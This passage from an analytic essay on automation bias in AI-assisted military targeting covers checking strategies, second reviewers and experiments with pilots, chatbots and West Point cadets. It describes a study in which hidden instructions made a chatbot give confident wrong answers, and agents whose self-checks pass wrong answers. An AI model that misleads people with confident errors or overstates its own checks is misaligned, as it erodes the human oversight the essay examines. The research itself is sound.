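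The rule also explains how a more accurate tool can let more errors through. Suppose the detector produces 1,000 positions and 5 percent are wrong. The analyst checks them all and catches nine errors in ten, so 5 of the 50 wrong positions pass. A new version is wrong only 2 percent of the time. The expected loss from an unchecked position is now 24 minutes, less than the half-hour a check takes, so she stops checking. All 20 errors pass, four times as many as before. Her choice makes sense in hours, because the total time spent on checks and wasted work falls from 600 hours to 400. But that total leaves out any other harm the 20 errors cause.

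Reviewers can choose how long to check, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an economic analysis of the time that AI saves, models when they should stop. Suppose that each further minute finds the same proportion of the remaining errors. A reviewer should stop when another minute would cost more than it saves. The share of outputs still wrong at that point depends on the cost of a minute and the loss from an error, not on how many errors there were at the start. A more accurate tool therefore lets her stop sooner but leaves the same share of outputs wrong. Greater accuracy reduces that share only once the tool is so good that she should not check at all.

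That result holds only if she knows the tool's real error rate. If she thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are, and still does some checking, she stops too early and ten times as many get through. *Counting the Bandages* tested these predictions on AI reviewers instead of people, so the exact proportions are unproven for human analysts. The direction of the effect is more certain, because in almost any version of the model a person who expects fewer errors spends less time looking for them.

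Errors are also harder to find when they are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI where mistakes do great harm, notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate number of rare items. An analyst who keeps checking may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* also gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate while the number of applications triples, so that harmful approvals rise by half. Errors would rise by the same proportion for a targeting staff that used a better tool to halve its error rate but worked through three times as many targets.

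People usually judge a machine's reliability from experience, which can mislead them. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes a near miss on an English railway in May 2015. Track workers had walked back from a job without having the line closed to trains, and nothing happened, so they assumed it would be safe to do the same after lunch. One uneventful walk is almost no evidence about the risk. A record of unchecked outputs is no better, because an analyst who does not check them will not learn which were wrong. Even a clean record of checked outputs proves less than people tend to think. If 300 such outputs contain no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent, a figure statisticians get by dividing three by the number of cases.

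### What a second check adds

Commands often respond to worries about a tool by adding another reviewer, but how much this helps depends on how the two checks are related. The table below shows how many of 1,000 errors would pass under different arrangements. In each row, the person misses 10 percent of the errors in the items she actually examines.

| Arrangement | Errors missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
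| One person working alone | 100 |
| Two independent checks that each miss 10% | 10 |
| Two such checks that share a source 80% of the time | 82 |
| An aid that misses 10%, and a person who checks 20% of what it clears | 82 |
| An aid that misses 30%, and a person who checks 20% of what it clears | 246 |

If two independent checks each miss 10 percent of errors, the first lets through 100 of 1,000 errors and the second misses 10 of those, for a combined miss rate of 1 percent. If the checks share a source in 80 percent of cases, the second repeats the first one's mistakes in those cases, and the combined miss rate stays at 10 percent. In the other 20 percent of cases it is 1 percent, so the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. The embassy in Belgrade passed several reviews because the databases shared an error, and more reviewers using those databases would have added almost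 nothing.

A person who checks only a fifth of what the aid clears also misses 82 of the 100 errors it lets through. She never looks at 80 of them, and she misses 2 of the 20 she examines. Statistics on missed errors would not distinguish her unit from one with a shared source, although her unit needs to check more often and the other needs a different source to check against.

An aid that misses 30 percent of errors is worse than no aid if she checks too little of what it clears. Out of 1,000 errors, it lets 300 through. She never sees 240 of those and misses 6 of the rest, so 24.6 percent of all errors pass, compared with 10 percent if she worked alone. The aid could still be useful if she kept checking, since reviewing everything it cleared would cut the misses to 3 percent. She has to examine about three-quarters of the cleared items to do better than she would alone, which may leave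 too little of the time saving her unit bought the aid for.

Using AI as the second checker raises the same question of independence. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model checking its own output cannot detect errors that it makes consistently. An AI that checks its work routinely can also miss many errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten AI agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. The agents tried to verify more than 99 percent of their completed answers. When a check reported an error, it was right about 93 percent of the time, but many wrong answers also passed. An analyst should therefore take such an agent's error reports seriously but treat a passed check as weak evidence that the answer is correct.

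### How much checking is enough

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how their colleagues diagnosed complacency. An operator with many instruments can't watch them all at once, so she should look least often at the ones that rarely go wrong. If the best schedule is to glance at one gauge every ten minutes, she will miss four out of five faults that last two minutes, even when she follows it exactly. A missed fault shows complacency only if she looked less often than the best schedule required. Aerossurance quotes Moray and Inagaki's view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

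The objection is sound but hard to apply, because experts disagree about the best schedule. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate one for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. According to the model, operators should sample the automated task equally often however reliable it is, whereas the rule p × L > c implies that people should check a reliable tool less. When the researchers applied their model to earlier data, people with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they should have. But they improved over time, which does not fit the idea that they had grown complacent. Anyone who calls an analyst complacent therefore has to say how much checking would have been right, and why.

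Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist whom Aerossurance also cites, would replace the word with two more specific faults. A person may underestimate a risk, or judge it correctly but accept it too readily. In terms of the rule, the first fault is getting p wrong and the second is giving L too little weight. Training on the tool's failures might correct p, but it would do little for a reviewer who knows the error rate and does not feel the loss. In targeting, that loss falls mainly on people the reviewer will never meet.

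That is one reason why a standard for lethal decisions cannot rest on what the reviewer personally stands to lose. Few people would agree to measure a wrongful death in staff hours, but even an absurdly low figure leads to a strict standard. If a strike on the wrong building counted as a loss of only 10,000 hours, about five years of one person's work, a half-hour check would be worthwhile unless the chance of error was below 1 in 20,000. To show that a tool was that reliable, its developers would need about 60,000 checked cases without an error, in conditions like those of the strike. Trusting a tool too much also does more harm than trusting it too little. Under the formula in *Counting the Bandages*, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses nearly five times as much as one who thinks them ten times more common, as long as both still do some checking.

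A serious argument against checking everything is that delay can also kill. If a launcher is about to fire at a city, c rises from half an hour of an analyst's time to the lives that the missile may take during the check. A quick strike could then be right even if the launcher's identification is doubtful. The argument is much weaker for a building that has stood for ten years and will still be there tomorrow.

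A suitable standard would require at least one check against an independent source for every proposed strike, unless waiting for it would put lives at risk. It would use the high end of the plausible range for the error rate, based on tests on the same kind of target in similar conditions. Checking only a sample would still be reasonable for work such as sorting photographs, provided that someone checked them more fully before anyone used them to justify a strike. Similarly, under the law of war, the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. "Feasible" allows for urgency, but a reviewer who had time to look at the available evidence and did not would not meet that duty.

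### Confidence without evidence

Some features of a report, most famously fluent prose, lower the reader's estimate of p without changing the real chance of error. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* argues that people mistake fluency for accuracy, though it bases this on its interpretation of earlier research, not a new experiment. The mistake is understandable because a human author who had not understood the intercepts would often write a muddled summary, so clear writing was some evidence of understanding. A language model, however, writes as fluently about what it has made up as about what the intercepts contain.

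The effect of AI answers on people's confidence is better documented than the role of fluency in that effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which consulting an AI system made people more confident even when it led them to wrong answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), wrong advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, although they had an incentive to be accurate. The researchers could not determine whether participants trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer once one was available, or took the AI's fluency as a sign that they didn't need to stop and think. They also chose questions the AI almost always got wrong, so the size of the effect with a mostly reliable tool is unknown.

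An official format can mislead in a similar way. Readers associate the headings and numbered paragraphs of a finished intelligence report with the work that normally precedes them, such as a comparison of sources and a review by a senior analyst. Software can now produce this format even when nobody has done that work. For example, putting the report on the Chinese ship into the standard format added nothing to its evidence.

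People can also mistake a precise number for a reliable one. A ten-digit grid reference identifies a spot to within a metre, but that spot may be on the wrong building. A detector may give an object a score of 0.94, which reflects how closely the pixels resemble launchers in its training images. The analyst cannot read this as a 94 percent chance that the object is a launcher unless someone has tested the detector on similar photographs and found that 94 percent of objects with that score are launchers.

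A long list of supporting items can do the most damage, because a reader who counts repeated reports as separate evidence can become far too confident. Suppose an analyst gives a house a 1 percent chance of being a command post, and each independent report is three times as likely to appear if the house is a command post as if it isn't. Two such reports multiply the odds by nine and raise the probability to about 8 percent. If software then displays twelve items that all repeat those two reports, and the analyst takes them for twelve independent reports, she will multiply the odds by three twelve times and arrive at 99.98 percent. The evidence still supports only about 8 percent, but she can find that out only if the display lets her trace each item to its origin.

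## Laboratory experiments on people who use automated advice

In a laboratory, researchers can decide when a tool will be wrong and ensure that its user has access to contrary evidence. Investigators of a real strike often cannot establish whether the tool was wrong or whether its user had access to such evidence. Psychologists have run experiments of this kind since the early 1990s, first in simulated cockpits, then with simulated weapons and recently with chatbots.

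Many of the experiments record only whether people agreed with the tool. That is weak evidence of whether they checked its advice, because someone who agrees may have looked at all the data and misread them, or might have given the same wrong answer without any tool. A few experiments also record which information people opened before they answered. These records help to distinguish people who follow a tool without consulting contrary evidence from people who know of the evidence and follow the tool anyway, a distinction made in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026).

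### Simulated cockpits

In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested pilots with a simulated engine fire. Some pilots used an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount, 75 percent of them complied, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake. The automated checklist therefore seems to account for about 50 of the 75 percentage points, and ordinary human error in an emergency for the rest. Many later experiments lack such a comparison group.

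*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested 80 students on a simplified flight simulation. The students steered, watched gauges and responded when a reading required action. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

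The aid failed to announce a few events. Students who had the aid responded to 59 percent of these events, while students without it responded to 97 percent. The unaided group's score shows that the gauges were legible and that there was enough time to read them, so the aided group's misses were omission errors in the strict sense. The aid also gave some wrong instructions, and students followed about 65 percent of them even though the gauges contradicted them. The unaided group received no instructions, so it has no comparable figure, and the researchers could not see whether a student had looked at the gauge first.

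Students might have been careless with an unfamiliar game, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested 25 airline pilots in a more realistic simulator. Several times the automation carried out an instruction incorrectly, for example by loading the wrong heading, and the error was visible on the displays. The pilots missed about 55 percent of these failures. Later an engine fire message appeared while the other engine indications remained normal, and every pilot who received it shut down the engine.

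Afterwards, about two-thirds of the pilots remembered at least one other sign of fire, such as a warning light or bell, that the simulator had never produced. They may have remembered what normally accompanies a fire message. People who approved a bad strike may likewise tell investigators, sincerely but wrongly, that they saw confirming evidence, and only a record of what was on their screens can show whether it was there.

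The false fire is a less clear case of automation bias than the missed headings. Pilots train to act quickly on fire warnings, and a real fire may leave little time to check the warning. All the pilots had the same automation, so the experiment can't show how many would have made these errors without it.

### Simulated targeting

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested automated advice on simulated weapons decisions in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants had to decide quickly which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. An automated aid either only organised the relevant information or also suggested decisions in one of three forms, the most directive of which was a single recommendation. The aid was right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other.

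When the aid was right, participants decided faster than they did unaided. When the 80-percent aid was wrong, their accuracy fell more if it had offered decisions than if it had only organised information. Wrong output from the 60-percent aid reduced accuracy in both cases. Plausibly, people who still have to compare the options themselves have a chance to notice an error, provided that most of the information they see is sound. The sample was small, and the researchers measured accuracy, speed and workload but did not record which data each participant examined.

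Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, studied displays for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. The operator had to pick a missile for a target that had just appeared. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), she argued from this and other work that a computer's recommendation can stop people from searching for a better option, especially when time is short. Like those of Rovira and colleagues, her results suggest that a recommendation saves time when it is right but does more harm than a plain display of the options when it is wrong.

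Soldiers on the ground can use a device that sends a signal to a distant figure and waits for a coded reply. The device reports "friend" if it receives a reply and only "unknown" if it doesn't, since a friendly soldier's equipment may have failed. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) simulated such a device in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. Participants had to decide whether to shoot, and an "unknown" was in fact an enemy either 67 or 80 percent of the time. Participants who were told the rate matched their reliance to it better than those who had to learn it from experience. Even a soldier who relies on the 80-percent signal appropriately will be wrong about one "unknown" in five if he has no other information. Those errors come from the limits of the device and should not be counted as automation bias.

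People can also rely too little on automated aids in a targeting task. In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) had nearly 275 students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. The students rated automated aids more highly than human ones, but when making decisions they leaned towards their own judgement and were more likely to neglect a useful automated aid than a useful human one. Questionnaire ratings are evidently a poor guide to how people will use a machine.

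### Experiments that recorded the checks

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured verification directly in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated process control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. To confirm a diagnosis, a participant had to open a known set of readings. The researchers logged which of these the participant opened and calculated how complete each check was.

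Participants generally opened fewer readings than they needed to check the aid's diagnosis. When the aid eventually gave a false diagnosis, those who accepted it tended to be those who had checked least. But incomplete checking did not always lead to an error, since one well-chosen reading may be enough to expose a wrong diagnosis. Recording only whether participants agreed with the aid would have identified the few who accepted the false diagnosis but missed the much more common habit of checking too little.

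In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Dietrich Manzey and colleagues reported that some participants accepted a false diagnosis even after opening all the readings needed to check it. These participants had either not taken in what they saw or discounted it.

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is much larger. In its first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia material. The screen showed the statement, the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, and a link to a Google search on the statement's subject. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and the more accurate they were, the better their chance of a further $20. The researchers recorded how long each answer took and whether the participant clicked the link. After each answer, they also asked whether the participant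 had used an outside source.

Participants clicked the link for 36 percent of statements but reported using an outside source for 64 percent. Some of the gap must come from people who searched in another window, and some may come from people who overstated how much they checked. The average answer took 47 seconds. When the AI rated a statement as certainly true, participants spent about 40 percent less time than when it gave even odds, and link clicks and reported use of outside sources fell in a similar way.

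Spending less time on those statements was partly sensible, because the AI's stated probabilities closely matched how often it was right, so a search would rarely have changed the answer. But participants often overruled the AI when its estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, even though they would have done better in those cases by simply adopting its answer. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 percent were true, and this overconfidence was worst among people who had not used an outside source.

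Participants were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost the same as the 73.3 percent they would have scored by copying the AI, but they got some different statements right. On statements where the AI gave even odds, they were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

This suggested a division of labour, which Agarwal and colleagues tested on new participants that September. They predicted 75.1 percent accuracy if the AI decided the clear cases alone and people decided the unclear ones while seeing its estimate. They expected accuracy to fall only to 74.8 percent if the estimate was hidden, and to 67.3 percent if people worked without AI. The second stage confirmed this order, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. Most of the gain came from not letting people overrule the AI's confident estimates, and showing them its uncertain ones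 added almost nothing.

Applying that conclusion to targeting would be rash. The researchers could calibrate the AI because they had almost 42,000 statements with known answers, and no command has confirmed the function of that many suspected command posts. The researchers also counted both kinds of mistake equally, but wrongly accepting a target has very different consequences from wrongly dismissing one. The finding about effort is more likely to apply to targeting, since it does not depend on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy.

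### Chatbots that are wrong half the time

The most widely quoted recent result comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint by Shaw and Nave (2026). They gave 1,372 people short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

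Participants with access to AI could consult a chatbot as often as they liked on each of seven problems, then typed their own final answers. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, and hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others. It sounded equally confident in both cases. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

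The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory, some of whom had access to a chatbot. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half the problems, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 80 percent of the time. People without access answered 46 percent of problems correctly. People with access answered 71 percent correctly when the chatbot was set to be right and 32 percent when it was set to be wrong. They were also about 12 points more confident on a 100-point scale than people without access, and their confidence did not fall reliably when they had received more wrong answers.

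The 80 percent figure overstates how many answers the chatbot turned from right to wrong. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and 54 percent of unaided answers were wrong. Out of every 100 problems with a faulty chatbot, participants consulted it on about 53 and followed it on about 42. About 14 more answers were wrong than without AI, which is still a serious effect. On balance, then, the chatbot changed about a third of those 42 answers from right to wrong, and most of the others would probably have been wrong anyway.

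The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants a limit of 30 seconds per problem. The third, with 450 participants, paid some of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether each answer was right. In both experiments, participants worked on one of the seven problems without AI, as a comparison. The table gives the results. The overall figure for the first experiment assumes equal numbers of problems with right and wrong advice.

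| Experiment and condition | Correct without AI | Correct with AI available, wrong about half the time | Wrong advice followed, when consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no limit or bonus | 46% | about 51% | 80% |
| 2: no time limit | 47% | 52% | 75% |
| 2: 30-second limit | 33% | 39% | 72% |
| 3: no bonus or feedback | 42% | 50% | 80% |
| 3: bonus and feedback | 64% | 63% | 58% |

The claim that people follow wrong AI advice about three-quarters of the time matches the results of the second experiment. People did worse under the time limit, but they did not follow wrong advice more often. They consulted the chatbot slightly less, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount with and without it. The limit seems to have lowered accuracy mainly by cutting short people's own reasoning. Some of the fall also reflects unfinished work, since late answers counted as wrong.

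*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article in Stanford's student newspaper, applies the experiment to war and states that the 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" of surrendering to a faulty AI, which the results of the second experiment do not support. The threefold change in those results is a fall in the odds of a correct answer, to about a third, among participants who used the chatbot once or never. Time pressure could still have the effect Gupta describes in a different set-up. Consulting this chatbot took some of the 30 seconds, whereas a targeting display labels the object before the analyst has started to think, so time pressure would favour the machine's answer more.

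Participants who were paid for accuracy and told their results rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20 percent in the group that got neither, and they accepted slightly more of the right advice. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) presents this as the optimistic finding. But these participants were right only 46 percent of the time when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64 percent when they had no chatbot. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. This matters because a command can easily reward accuracy but often cannot tell an analyst within seconds, or ever, whether she was right.

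In the first four rows of the table, people did better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than without one. The problems were hard, and people were at least somewhat better at rejecting bad answers than at finding good ones alone. If people behaved as they did in the first experiment, a chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. A commander who looks only at average accuracy could therefore conclude that a very poor tool is worth having, while analysts record its errors with added confidence.

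Unlike Bahner and colleagues, Shaw and Nave did not record whether participants verified the advice. They inferred a lack of scrutiny from the answers. Participants had no separate source to open and could check the chatbot only by solving the problem again. Agarwal and colleagues found too little deference to AI, and Shaw and Nave found too much, but these results do not contradict each other. Agarwal's AI showed its uncertainty, and people gave its justified confidence too little weight. Shaw and Nave's chatbot sounded equally sure when it was right and when it was wrong, so people had little to go on except their own reasoning.

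### What raises and lowers checking

How well people check an automated tool depends on how reliable it is, and may depend as much on whether that reliability stays constant. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people noticed about 33 percent of the malfunctions it missed. When its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes, they noticed about 82 percent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. An analyst would presumably stay more alert with a detector that fails occasionally and unpredictably than with one that has worked the same way all week.

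In the same study, people who had nothing to do except monitor the engine caught the failures efficiently at every level of reliability. This fits the theory that complacency arises when tasks compete for attention. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found automation bias in single medical tasks such as reading heart traces and looking for cancer on scans. The tasks differ in how hard the evidence is to interpret. Anyone who looks at a gauge can see that the needle is in the red zone, but a faint shadow on a scan can leave room for doubt even after a long look. Most work on satellite images resembles reading the scan, so relieving analysts of other duties might help less than the engine experiment suggests.

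Expertise does not reliably protect people from automation bias. In the 1998 cockpit study, the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, perhaps because they had seen the automation work correctly more often. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. That group had only five people, and the figures compare good advice with bad advice, not with no advice. Skill in reading scans seems to have helped the experts recognise wrong suggestions, though they still misclassified more than half of those scans. Skill at a task may therefore reduce automation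 bias, while experience with the automation may increase it.

The form of the advice also affects automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues conclude from Parasuraman and Manzey's review that bias increases when a tool recommends a specific action instead of supporting the person's analysis, and Rovira's results agree. Bias also increases when the tool doesn't show how confident it is in each case. By this standard, a ranked list of targets with a suggested weapon is riskier than a map of the underlying reports, even if both come from the same software.

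In the first Wharton experiment, participants who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more and had much higher odds of following it when it was wrong. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers. In the second experiment, intelligence did not predict who followed the chatbot, but that analysis combined right and wrong advice. Earlier experiments by Skitka and colleagues suggest that trust matters most when all the evidence is easy to see. In that condition, believing that computers decide better than people strongly predicted compliance. When the evidence took effort to obtain, the belief was only weakly related to errors, and vigilance mattered more.

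### What laboratories cannot show

Participants in these experiments had at most a few cents at stake. Higher stakes might make people check more, as the bonus and feedback perhaps did at Wharton. But they might also make an analyst reluctant to overrule a machine and risk blame for missing a real launcher. No ethical experiment can expose participants to the consequences of a mistaken strike, so the effect of stakes that high has to remain an open question.

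Long practice is almost as hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The participants used their tools for minutes or hours, while an analyst may use the same detector every day for a year. She could learn when it fails, or see it succeed so often that she stops checking it. The pilots in the 1998 study had years of practice with automated cockpits, so of these participants they most resemble such an analyst, but the researchers observed them only during a short simulated flight.

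Errors are also far too common in the laboratory. The Wharton chatbot was wrong about half the time, and Rovira's better aid was wrong one time in five. Suppose that a targeting tool is wrong once in 1,000 cases. A participant who judged 40 cases, as in the second stage of the fact-checking experiment, would have about a 4 percent chance of seeing even one error. With 1,000 such participants, the researchers would observe about 40 errors. Most researchers therefore raise the error rate, but this alerts participants to a problem that they are expected to overlook. The false engine fire avoids this difficulty by surprising each pilot only once, but a single trial gives little evidence of how often that pilot would miss later errors.

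Finally, most participants worked alone and could act on their doubts immediately. They had no commander waiting for a list of targets, no daily quota and no earlier reviewer's approval to question. The intelligence officer who telephoned his doubts about the Belgrade target would have counted in any of these experiments as having rejected the wrong answer, even though the strike went ahead.

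## Survey experiments with cadets, officers and the public

Most laboratory participants were students, paid volunteers or civilian pilots, and military staff might behave differently. Political scientists have tried to test this with survey experiments, which present a simplified military decision to hundreds or thousands of people online. Some have gone to cadets, serving officers and other military personnel.

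### The aircraft identification task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the same exercise to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The samples were nationally representative, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. The survey ran in 2022, and the study appeared in a journal in 2024.

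Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They started with five untimed practice rounds and learned immediately after each one whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds per round, and parts of the aircraft were obscured. In the harder rounds, which came last, one of the three features could be hidden completely.

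After each first answer, a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and the respondent could keep or change the answer. Respondents read on screen that this adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and the first answer stood. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so advisers described as extensively tested were wrong as often as those described as still in testing.

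The main measure was switching, meaning any change of answer after advice. Respondents switched 23 percent of the time. This figure alone does not measure bias, because it includes changes that corrected a mistake. Measuring bias requires knowing whether the first answer and the advice were right.

Suppose the aircraft is an enemy. If the respondent first identifies it correctly and the algorithm then labels it friendly, switching is a commission error and keeping her answer is a correct rejection of bad advice. If she first answers "friendly" and the algorithm labels the aircraft an enemy, switching is the correct use of the tool and refusing to switch counts as algorithm aversion. When the advice agrees with her first answer, keeping that answer doesn't show her attitude to the tool.

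### Reliance rises and falls with knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn scored each respondent's background in AI by combining a short quiz, experience with programming and AI applications, and general exposure to the subject. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They based this prediction on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that beginners often overestimate how well they understand a subject.

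As respondents' background scores increased, the rate at which they switched their answers on an algorithm's advice rose and then fell. With other characteristics held at their averages, the predicted rate was 20 percent for respondents with the lowest score, 25 percent at the peak and 16 percent for those with the highest score. The simple averages also rose and then fell, so the pattern doesn't come only from the statistical model. But few respondents scored near the top of the scale. About three-quarters of the scores were below 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

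The curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often the algorithm misled them. A switching rate of 16 percent could reflect good judgement or stubbornness. Another result points towards good judgement. Among respondents who had done worst during practice, those with more background in AI made better use of the algorithm's corrections, and their accuracy rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

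The other effects were mostly small. Harder rounds raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an algorithm and by 4 points when it was a human. This is sensible, since respondents who cannot see the tail have more reason to ask for help. Describing the adviser as extensively tested added less than 2 points for either kind. People deferred most to a well-tested human, but when testing was incomplete they preferred the algorithm. How much testing the algorithm had undergone mattered more to respondents who trusted AI in general than to those who distrusted it.

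Respondents who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after more than 25 percent of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect practice score. Horowitz and Kahn treat practice scores as a measure of self-confidence, but the scores also measure skill, and someone who is bad at recognising aircraft has a good reason to take advice.

### West Point cadets and the public

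In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with everyone in the nine-country 2022 survey who was 25 or under and had attended university, a total of 702 people.

The study tested three hypotheses. The first was that cadets would show more automation bias than the public, because officers expect to decide quickly in battle and may not know the technical limits of AI. The second was that cadets would show less, because they study AI and expect to depend on such tools in combat. The third was that cadets would show less algorithm aversion, because military training accustoms them to decision aids.

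The researchers looked for bias only in the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough of the aircraft to identify it themselves. The table gives the main results.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when testing was incomplete | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
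| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong (95% interval) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) |
| Published rate of algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The results are consistent with the second hypothesis but not the first. The estimated chances adjust for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and trust in AI. In the underlying regression, a cadet's odds of following wrong AI advice were about 39 percent of a civilian's. The standard error implies a 95 percent interval from 19 to 81 percent, so the true difference could be very large or fairly modest. In a simpler model in the appendix, the difference is 10.5 percentage points, with an interval from about 3 to 18. The intervals are wide because the cadets made only 20 such errors in total.

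Those percentages may understate the difference, because only a respondent whose first answer was right can switch to a wrong one. If the cadets were also better at the real rounds, they had more opportunities to be misled and still made that switch less often.

Kahn and colleagues report that their third hypothesis failed because cadets and civilians rejected correct advice equally often. The published aversion rates do not support that conclusion. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, and correct advice can contradict only a respondent whose first answer was wrong. For cadets to have really rejected correct advice in 44 percent of all rounds, their first answers would have had to be wrong in nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. In the practice rounds, they had been right 77 percent of the time. The count almost certainly includes people whose first answer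 was right, matched the AI's advice and stayed the same. The same problem affects the paper's claim that aversion was much more common than bias in both groups. Whether cadets are less averse to algorithms than civilians remains unknown.

This gap also matters for the second hypothesis. Someone who never changes an answer makes no commission errors in this task, and the cadets changed theirs only a little more than half as often as the public, whoever gave the advice. The paper's text and its summary table give different switching rates, but the ratio between the groups is similar. A usable measure of aversion would have shown how often the cadets accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer, which is needed to tell good judgement from reluctance to change.

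Kahn and colleagues see good judgement in how the cadets responded to the adviser's description. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or algorithm, was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the public. The cadets' response was reasonable given the information on the screen, but that information was useless in this experiment because advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others. A unit that receives a tool with a certificate of testing is in a similar position until somebody compares the tool's output with known cases.

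### Whether education explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more discerning, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more than the public sample. About 14 percent of them answered both quiz questions correctly, and their average background score was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the public. They were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers. More of the public agreed than disagreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while slightly more of the cadets disagreed than agreed.

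The measured part of AI education does not appear to account for the cadets' lower error rate. In the regression, neither people's AI background scores nor their trust in AI made a detectable difference to errors, and the cadets' error rate was a little under half the public's both before and after the adjustment. This isn't conclusive, because the regression tested for a linear relationship and would have missed much of a curve like the one in the 2022 survey.

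Skill at the task may explain more of the difference between the cadets and the public. The public sample got 52 percent right in practice, and guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 percent. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an algorithm that has supposedly been extensively tested, even if the researchers then record a commission error. A cadet who recognises the tail has a reason to reject the algorithm's answer. The regression controls for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill crudely, and any difference in skill they miss can show up as an effect of West Point.

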